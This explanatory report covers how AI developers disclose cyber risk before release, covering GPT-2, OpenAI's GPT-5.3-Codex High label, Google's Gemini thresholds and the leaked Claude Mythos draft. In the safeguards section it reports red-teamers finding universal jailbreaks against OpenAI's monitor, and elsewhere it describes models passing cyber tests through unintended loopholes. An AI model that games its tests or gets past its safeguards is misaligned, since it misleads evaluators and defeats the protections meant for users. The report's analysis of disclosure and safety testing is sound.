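# How AI developers disclose and describe the cyber risk of models they have not yet released

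## What a developer can disclose before launch, and why it is difficult

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and write computer code. By 2026 the strongest of these models could also find security flaws in other people's software and write code to exploit them, a job that used to take a skilled researcher weeks. The developer of such a model usually learns of this ability before anyone outside the company, and then has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and how certain to sound, sometimes while its own tests are still running. Pre-launch disclosure is anything a developer says about a model's risks before its general release, from a private briefing for a government agency to a public blog post.

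### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider crash a program, make it leak data, or take control of the computer it runs on. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to do one of these things. A patch is the fix that the program's maker releases. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to prepare. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, counting only flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public.

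Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, but attackers have less to do once they find one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker only has to write an exploit and use it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. According to figures Mosk cites, a zero-day flaw stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects an attack that uses it.

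Attacking software and repairing it both begin with finding a flaw, so a model that is good at finding flaws can help attackers and defenders alike. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early-warning system, treats finding zero-days to cripple infrastructure and finding them to fix them as the same capability. Anthropic wrote much the same about Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, the company said it had not trained the model to hack. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and that British government testers found it to be the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from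 start to finish. A developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping its ability to fix them, but it can control who gets the model and which requests the model refuses.

### Who needs to know, and when

The public needs the least detail. People want to know whether to expect more attacks, whether they should do anything (mostly, install updates promptly) and how much to believe the company.

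Customers need to know what they will be able to buy, which tasks the safeguards will block, and what the model might do on their own machines. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that coding assistants often run on a user's computer with access to the user's files, so a customer could accidentally trigger a model's hacking skills.

Governments and evaluators need evidence they can check, including what the tests were, how often the model succeeded, and whether its safeguards were switched on. The main evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists steps a government can take with good information, including testing similar models to see how widespread a capability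 is, checking whether the computers that run the electricity grid need strengthening, warning allies, and asking the developer to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). The proposal also quotes Ted Lieu, a US congressman, who told POLITICO that being scared of advanced models gave him nothing to legislate on, and that he would need to know the threat or the harm.

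Defenders, the people who maintain software and guard networks, need time and something specific to work on. A browser engineer can repair a particular flaw that the developer reports, or use access to the model to find flaws, but cannot repair anything knowing only that the model can break browsers.

These needs conflict because detail that helps an evaluator or a defender may also help an attacker. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders keep their lead only while attackers do not know the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. The paper therefore proposes that, before any public disclosure, "finders" (usually the developer) privately report the capability to a coordinator, preferably inside government, which would then inform the defenders who can act on it.

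A developer can disclose a model's cyber risk at several points before launch. Later disclosures rest on better evidence but leave defenders less time to prepare. The earliest point is during training. In a worked example in the same proposal, a developer tests a model partway through a training run, finds a sharp increase in its ability to attack critical infrastructure, and immediately reports this to the coordinator, which brings in the US cyber-defence agency CISA to verify the result. A warning at this stage gives defenders the most time but has the least evidence behind it, since the model is unfinished and further training may change what it can do.

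The developer can next disclose the numbers from its first internal tests of a finished or nearly finished model, though no outsider has checked them yet. It may also lose control of when the information comes out, as Anthropic did when a draft about Mythos leaked.

Early access lets chosen customers, defenders or evaluators use the model, so someone else can confirm or dispute the developer's account for the first time. These testers are not fully independent, because the developer picks them and can drop them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that testers need not fear losing it after an unflattering finding. The model can also leak. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted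 service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

At launch, the developer usually publishes a system card, a long document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is normally the fullest account the company gives, and it tends to come out the same day that customers, including attackers, can start using the model.

Developers also commit themselves in advance through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability defined before a model exists. Landolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain thresholds at which the company must add protections or hold the model back. Thresholds make disclosure more disciplined, because a company that announces that a model has reached one has to specify which. The disclosure is still not independent, because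 the same company defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result.

### Ninety days for a flaw

Security researchers have long dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes the practice as three decades old.

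The usual disclosure deadline is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, follows a "90+30" rule (Willis, 2021). A maker has 90 days to produce a patch, and if it does so in time, the team withholds the technical details for another 30 days while users install the patch. The team now also tells the public that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it to the maker, naming the maker, the product and the date the 90 days end, but still withholds the technical details until later (Willis, 2025).

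A disclosure deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately, which helps attackers, and keeping it secret indefinitely, which lets the maker leave it unfixed. Mosk cites one estimate that attacks through a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. According to Landolt and colleagues, the compromise works when attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before someone else rediscovers it, and working back from the patch to an exploit takes longer than installing the patch. They argue that AI weakens all three conditions, since many people can now rediscover a flaw with little effort, and the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

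AI developers also find software flaws on a large scale. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets out OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws in other people's software, which OpenAI expected AI to make necessary. Anthropic has a similar policy for flaws that Claude finds. The volume of reports strains the disclosure system. As of 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects, with 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight, known to be patched. That gap is large, though some of the reports are presumably recent and Anthropic may not hear of every fix. Earlier in the year, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without being published.

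*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* "loosely" borrows the scheme for disclosing software flaws and applies it to a model's hacking ability. The private channel and the early warning work for models too, but the repair step does not, because it relies on a maker being able to remove a flaw from its own product. A developer can restrict its own model, but it cannot remove the ability to find flaws from the world. The rest of the remedy is to repair whatever the model could attack, in software from thousands of makers, and that work is never complete.

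Developers also have a harder time specifying what they are disclosing. *FLARE-AI* observes that AI models behave probabilistically and have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. A model succeeds at an attack exercise in some attempts and fails in others, and its success rate depends on the instructions, the tools and the number of tries.

Timing is also difficult. With an ordinary software flaw, an outsider sets the disclosure deadline, which puts pressure on the maker. A model developer finds the risk, owns the model and sets the schedule itself, and it loses sales every week it delays. Its real deadline is when a rival matches the model's abilities, and it does not know that date. Secrecy may keep attackers from a software flaw for a while, but it does not stop another company from training a model with the same ability, and the cost of matching an existing model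 tends to fall. Researchers, including Landolt and colleagues, have begun to model how long a head start defenders should get.

### Warnings that also sell

A developer's warning that its model is skilled at breaking into computers can be honest and still be an effective advertisement. A model that finds mistakes in software that no human noticed is likely to be very good at programming, which customers pay for. By contrast, a carmaker that warns of faulty brakes makes its car less attractive. Readers cannot tell from the warning alone whether the developer meant to raise an alarm, promote the model, or both.

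A developer's motive is hard to establish, so it seems more useful to look at how it supports its claims. It might publish figures, describe its tests well enough for someone else to repeat them, or let people outside the company run the model. It might also give something up, such as months of revenue, but even that is ambiguous, because a product that few people are allowed to use attracts attention.

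If a developer overstates a model's cyber risk, defenders put their limited time into the wrong problem, officials make rules for a danger that does not arrive, and people discount the next warning, which may be accurate. If it stays silent, defenders lose weeks in which they could have patched, and governments first learn of the model's abilities from an attack. Reporting rules can push companies toward either mistake. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* predicts that vague definitions would lead some companies to report everything for fear of liability and overwhelm the people who read the reports, while others would hold back because they doubted that the law protected them.

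Outsiders can detect an overstated risk more easily than a missing warning. They can check a published claim against later evidence, but they may never learn that a company considered a warning and dropped it. Critics of developers are therefore likely to focus on overstatement, even if silence does as much damage.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI faced most of these difficulties when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords and similar information). The list did not include finding or exploiting software flaws.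 OpenAI released a much smaller model, withheld the full one, and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, citing biotechnology and cybersecurity as precedents.

In May OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full model with a plan to release larger versions over time, which it called staged release. It had released a version with 124 million parameters in February, and followed it with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures circulate.) Selected partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. By August these partners included Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

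The partners' work gave the warning some support. In August, OpenAI reported a survey by the Cornell researchers in which 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, well short of the 99.9 per cent or more that it thought a working system would need. But in its final update, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It released the full model partly because readers found its text only marginally more credible than the previous version's, rating it 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale.

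The ability was real, but the harm had not appeared. This does not prove that the fear was baseless, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months, and OpenAI conceded that it could not see every threat. It also does not prove that the delay prevented anything, because by August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a bid for publicity from the first week. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who saw it as a fear-mongering publicity stunt, and added that outsiders could not fully verify the results. In a blog essay that February, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton reported Anima Anandkumar's charge that OpenAI was using talk of danger as clickbait. Lipton allowed that the concern might be sincere,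 but he argued that GPT-2 was good, ordinary research that any of dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing. He also objected that the big news stories had appeared in step with OpenAI's own post. The replications support his claim that others could produce such a model, though they took longer than he guessed. OpenAI had itself said in February that others could reproduce the work, and that it hoped only to limit who did so at first and to gain time for discussion. Its post combined warning with promotion, including a table of record scores, a list of malicious uses and an invitation to apply for a job.

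According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as deliberate hype. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm, though they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Vanya Cohen, who had rebuilt an open version of GPT-2, argued that secrecy slowed the search for countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI cited help with detection as a reason for releasing the full model in November 2019.

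The phrase "too dangerous to release", by which most people remember the episode, does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". One day later, The Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which presented a tentative decision about a category of misuse as the makers' definite judgment of their own product. In April 2026, an Indian Express article about Mythos still put the phrase in quotation marks and credited it to Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019, signed the original post and now runs Anthropic.

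## Risk labels given as a precaution: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it had no scale for rating the model's danger, and newspapers made their own judgments. By 2026 the largest developers tested models against capability thresholds and announced the result as a level, such as OpenAI's High or Google's Cyber Uplift Level 1. The level is short enough for a headline, and it commits the company to certain safeguards. When tests do not settle whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer can make a precautionary designation. This means treating the model as having reached the threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has.

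### Fifty-seven days' notice

OpenAI began warning about the High level of cyber risk before it had placed any model at that level. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI wrote that the model did not reach High but that it expected models to do so "in the near future". On 10 December, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was now planning "as though each new model could reach" High. Its main evidence came from capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

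News outlets disagreed about how strong a claim this was. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented it as a forecast that the next models would probably be dangerous. Coulton's short Bloomberg item, *OpenAI* (2025), reported only the planning assumption. Bloomberg's account was closer to the December text, but Axios' reading was partly excusable because OpenAI had made an outright forecast in November.

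GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to get the label, launched on 5 February 2026, 57 days after the December warning and less than the 90 days a software maker usually gets to fix a single flaw. The warning also gave defenders little to act on, because it did not specify a model, launch date or type of software at risk. OpenAI did promise them a "trusted access" programme and free scans of selected open-source projects by Aardvark, its tool for finding flaws. The first Codex model released after the warning, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*.

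### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The December post had described the same level as the ability to develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion is a lower bar than automating one, so the threshold was unclear from the two documents.

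OpenAI tests for High indirectly. It studied past attacks that had caused severe harm, concluded that each had required the same three skills, and chose a test for each skill. It calls the pass marks "canary thresholds". A model must reach all of them to be High, but reaching them does not prove that it is.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, professional level | Find and exploit flaws in set puzzles | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
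| CVE-Bench | Exploit real flaws in web applications, consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range | Complete an attack on a simulated network from start to finish | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. Its clearest gain was on the cyber range, where a scenario counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On CVE-Bench, the score rose only from 87 to 90 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the gain represents about three extra successes in 102 attempts. Yet OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High because it lacked consistency, the skill CVE-Bench is meant to measure. The text of the card does not give the pass marks. The mark for CVE-Bench may lie between the two models' scores, in which case a few attempts helped decide the label, although OpenAI's safety advisers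 also weighed other evidence.

OpenAI is frank about the weaknesses of these tests. The puzzles cover isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. The company therefore calls strong results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The model failed the two scenarios that most resembled a defended or complicated network, and a third that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved. (The card's prose credits that earlier success to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the card's own table of results does not.)

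"Treated as High" means only that OpenAI could not rule out that the model reached the threshold. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that it did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this qualification in a post on X, which presumably had far more readers than the system card. He called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models, tested a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and found mixed results. The model succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 per cent at evading detection. The general-purpose GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not labelled High, scored 100, 80 and 53 per cent. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, but it shows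 no large improvement over GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the longer, more realistic scenarios in a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture", which seems a fair reading of its results.

The US government's testers at CAISI found more cause for concern. According to OpenAI, they used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open- and closed-source software, and it was still producing new findings after tens of hours. This is better evidence of real-world ability than a puzzle score, but OpenAI does not report how many bugs CAISI found or how serious they were.

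### Identity checks for security workers

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to the public despite the label. Any logged-in user could use its advanced cyber abilities by default, while automated systems checked for suspicious activity. To keep access to those abilities, frequent users had to prove their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme covers work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), searching for vulnerabilities and taking malware apart to study it. Members are still monitored and can lose access if they keep asking for help with harmful actions.

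For a customer, these rules are the most useful information that comes with the label. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, explains that the company's monitors send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI considers less capable at cyber work. A security worker might therefore pay for one model and sometimes get another. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, but on a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24 per cent of the answers its monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories. People who do legitimate security work are the most likely to trigger the monitor.

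The High rating covers only what the model can do. The card reports separately on how well the safeguards hold, and the results are mixed. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get past a safeguard for any request. They found six that defeated the monitor on every test request. UK AISI built one in about ten hours that obtained forbidden output for 78 per cent of test requests when allowed 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged that the six jailbreaks did not justify delaying the launch, because other layers of protection remained and it could ban abusive accounts. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that make its safeguards look fallible, but few people who heard that the model was rated High will have seen them.

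In a note in the card, OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous about the safeguards required when staff use a High model internally. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal unsupervised over a long period. It acknowledged in the same card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

### Google's alert threshold and critical level

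Google uses two thresholds for cyber risk, while OpenAI's card uses one. The more serious is the critical capability level, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines by the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm if nobody adds protections. A model reaches the cyber version, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

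The other threshold is the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the critical level as an early warning. If a model crosses it, that model's successors might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. The idea goes back to the framework's first version, in which Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

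Once a model reaches the critical level, Google must produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it outside the company. At the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually adds protections. If Google decides that the model is still far from that level, the plan may instead raise the alert threshold. This is sensible, since an alert that every model triggers is not useful, but it means that outsiders cannot treat the threshold as fixed.

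Google also labels models as a precaution. If the evidence does not settle whether a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google designates it as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds protections accordingly. In April 2026 it introduced another type of threshold, the tracked capability level, for significant but less than severe harm, but it has not set one for cyber.

### Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

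Google's early reports drew complaints mainly because they were late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had still not published a safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The delay looks worse in hindsight because Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was its first model to reach the cyber alert threshold.

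Google's later reports came out sooner and contained more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate safety report for it that month. Neither gives the day, so it is unclear from them whether they came out with the model or up to two weeks later.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is the most informative of these documents on cyber risk. To decide what to test, Google took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts how much each stage had cost the attackers and how far AI might lower that cost. It then gave the model 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. The model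 finished none of a new set of 13 more realistic challenges, each requiring a complete attack in several stages, so Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the 13 new challenges. Google called those results preliminary and published almost nothing about them except the score. It did not report how far the model got in each challenge, so readers cannot tell whether it failed at the first stage or the last. Google also said that outside testers had reached similar conclusions, but did not name them. The newsletter writer thezvi, who reviews the safety documents of each major model, objected that this left readers nothing to verify, since a named organisation could at least have confirmed Google's account.

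Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. According to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' published terms, Google's model card also placed it above the alert threshold and below the critical level. Google had now given Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same rating. Gemini 3 Pro had solved almost twice as many hard challenges as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

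### The restricted start of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to vetted security workers in its Fairwind Program. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote in a post, "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (quoted in BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). Google gave no date for general release. It said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release model access and would use early testers' feedback to improve the safeguards. The trade press reported that vetted defenders would get the model with fewer restrictions than everyone else. Kovacs (2026) made the strongest claim, in an article titled *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

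The announcement was also a product launch. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports the prices, a record score of 77.9 per cent on a software engineering benchmark, and Google's claim that Argon had found a serious flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google said other companies' leading models had missed the flaw. Neither news account names the software. Google may have had a good reason to withhold the name, since hospitals might not yet have installed a fix, but without it nobody outside Google could check the claim or the comparison with rival models.

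Google published its detailed account of Argon's risks after the restricted release began. Its post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), appeared on 13 October, 13 days into the release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has separate sections on cyber threat models, independent testing, resistance to jailbreaks and the Fairwind Program. The delay is easier to defend than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the first users were a small vetted group. Google's framework also lets the company skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the risk. It is unclear whether Google used that exception for Argon.

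The report's main finding on cyber is hard to interpret. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. "Unmitigated" makes clear that the finding describes the model without its safeguards, but "approaching" is ambiguous. By Google's own definitions, a model past the alert threshold is already approaching the critical level, and Gemini models had been past that threshold since 2.5 Pro. Taken literally, the sentence adds nothing to what Google had said a year earlier. But Google also described a "significant step up in capability" and new protections, which suggests that it meant something stronger. Google could have settled this by saying whether Argon carried the "cannot rule out being at the CCL" designation.

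The report is 217 pages long and much fuller than Google's earlier ones, and thezvi welcomed the length. He still could not interpret many scores, and he accused Google of choosing which older model to compare Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Why High and Uplift Level 1 do not line up

Google and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from similar test failures. Gemini 3 Pro did very well on separate tasks but completed none of Google's 13 realistic attacks, and Google ruled out the critical level. GPT-5.3-Codex also did well on separate tasks and completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, but OpenAI treated it as High. The tests differ, and GPT-5.3-Codex had strong results on OpenAI's own cyber range, so the models may have differed considerably in capability. Still, the evidence does not support concluding from the two companies' levels that OpenAI's model was more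 dangerous.

One reason is that the two companies measure different things. OpenAI assesses a model's ability, specifically whether it removes bottlenecks for attackers. Google assesses how much extra harm would result, and in September 2025 it changed its method to rely less on "model capability in isolation". When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a critical level, it also considers whether rivals already offer something similar with weaker protections. The same model could therefore look riskier or safer to Google depending on what other companies had released.

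The scoring rules differ too. OpenAI allowed 16 attempts at each cyber range scenario, while Google allowed between 10 and 200 at each challenge, and more attempts give a model more chances to succeed by luck. Both companies found a model succeeding in a way the test designers had not intended. OpenAI closed the loophole and retested GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved one of the two affected scenarios properly and failed the other. Google's experts read the transcripts of two such successes, decided that Gemini 3 Pro could probably have solved the challenges as intended, and counted both.

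No common scale exists to resolve this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry's own association, notes that every member has published a framework covering advanced cyber threats, and that firms find it hard to set thresholds and test against them. Some firms had no threshold to compare. The Future of Life Institute's survey of company practices, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), recorded that Anthropic tested its models' cyber skills without a formal cyber threshold at any of its safety levels.

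A developer can also publish a risk level without the full reasoning behind it. Samadi compared documents from several developers in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* and concluded that readers often get a summary of a company's judgement with "only partial traceability" to how the company reached it. GPT-5.3-Codex is an example, because OpenAI did not state the pass marks.

Other developers give outsiders less information. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model less able than a human professional to carry out complete cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a cybersecurity section under the company's own framework, alongside sections on weapons and manipulation. Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. Developers that release their models' weights cannot send a suspicious request to a weaker model or ask a user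 for identification once the model is running on someone else's computer, so a risk label applied after release can trigger few safeguards.

### When caution becomes routine

The case for precautionary labels is that conclusive proof a model can automate serious attacks might come only from a serious attack, while safeguards take months to build. OpenAI describes its cyber safeguards as the product of an "intensive, months-long" effort, so work on them must have begun well before it had the final test results. Wrongly withholding a High label would also do more harm than wrongly applying one. If GPT-5.3-Codex was not really High, some security workers went through needless identity checks and had harmless requests rerouted. If it was High, waiting for proof would have given attackers access to the model under weaker monitoring. CAISI's discovery of new bugs suggests that the cautious choice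 was sensible.

The objection to such labels is that every new model soon has one, so customers cannot use them to tell which models deserve more care. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a company that cannot rule out a risk level for one model will rarely be able to rule it out for the next. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) remarked that the December warning should surprise "exactly no one", even before OpenAI had applied the High cyber label to any model. OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High for biology, also as a precaution. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* used the "cannot rule out" wording again, for a model called Astra and the next level up, Critical.

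A precautionary label is also very hard to prove wrong. If no attacks follow, the developer can credit its safeguards, and if attacks do follow, it can point to its warning. The label may still be honest, but the developer risks little by applying it.

Google later settled such a question for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It initially could not rule out that the model had reached Google's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not, and reported the change in the Gemini 3 Pro document. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex does not commit the company to a similar review or specify what result would lead it to remove the label.

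## The leaked draft about Claude Mythos and the words "step change"

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, where anyone could find it. OpenAI and Google had chosen when to announce their risk labels, but the leak took that choice away from Anthropic. Until Anthropic launched the model 12 days later, on 7 April, the public had to judge it mainly from quoted parts of the draft and a few sentences from a spokesperson.

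### Close to 3,000 open files

The draft was in Anthropic's content management system, the software the company uses to publish its website. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do that for some files. The system required no login, so anyone with the technical knowledge could query it for its contents and open pages that Anthropic had never published.

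Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the material for Fortune and counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos. Accounts differ on who found the documents about the model. Fortune's main story, Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), credits Pauwels and Roy Paz, of the security company LayerX, with separately locating and reviewing them. Quartz credits Nolan with the discovery and reports that both men assessed the files at Fortune's request.

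Fortune told Anthropic about the open files that Thursday, and Anthropic shut off public access. A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", denied that Claude had played any part, and said the files did not involve customer data or the company's core systems. Fortune published both stories at about 10:30 that evening, New York time.

Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Carelessness seems the more likely explanation for both leaks, because a company might leak a flattering draft on purpose but has no obvious reason to leak its own source code.

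### Two descriptions of one model

Fortune printed parts of the draft and of the spokesperson's reply. The draft used two names, Mythos and Capybara, apparently for the same model.

| Subject | Draft post | Spokesperson's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" | "a step change and the most capable we've built to date" |
| Cyber ability | "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" | "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" |
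| Cyber risk | Coming models will exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders" | None named in the parts Fortune printed |
| First users | Organisations that need a head start in strengthening their code | "a small group of early access customers", as is standard in the industry |
| Wider release | Not ready, and expensive to run | Anthropic is "being deliberate" about it |

Like the statement, the draft was meant for the public, so it can't simply be read as Anthropic's private opinion. Nolan describes it as a formatted web page with headings and a publication date, so Anthropic had considered showing customers even its most alarming lines. When Fortune asked about the files, Anthropic called them "early drafts of content considered for publication". In the remarks that Fortune printed, it neither stood by the claims about cyber ability nor withdrew them.

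### What each phrase claimed

The draft's closest thing to a measurement was its claim that the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Fortune's articles do not name the tests or give any scores. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic had reported in February that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Readers could infer that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but not whether it was slightly or vastly better than a model already on sale.

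"Far ahead of any other AI model" is a comparison with rivals, which is harder to support. Anthropic could test models that other companies had released, but presumably not their unreleased ones. Readers could look up OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.3-Codex but had no Mythos figures to compare them with. The lead might also have been short. Higgins (2026) reported in IT Brew five days after the leak that a coming OpenAI model, codenamed Spud, was said to rival Mythos. The draft allowed for this by including the word "currently", though headlines had little space to include it.

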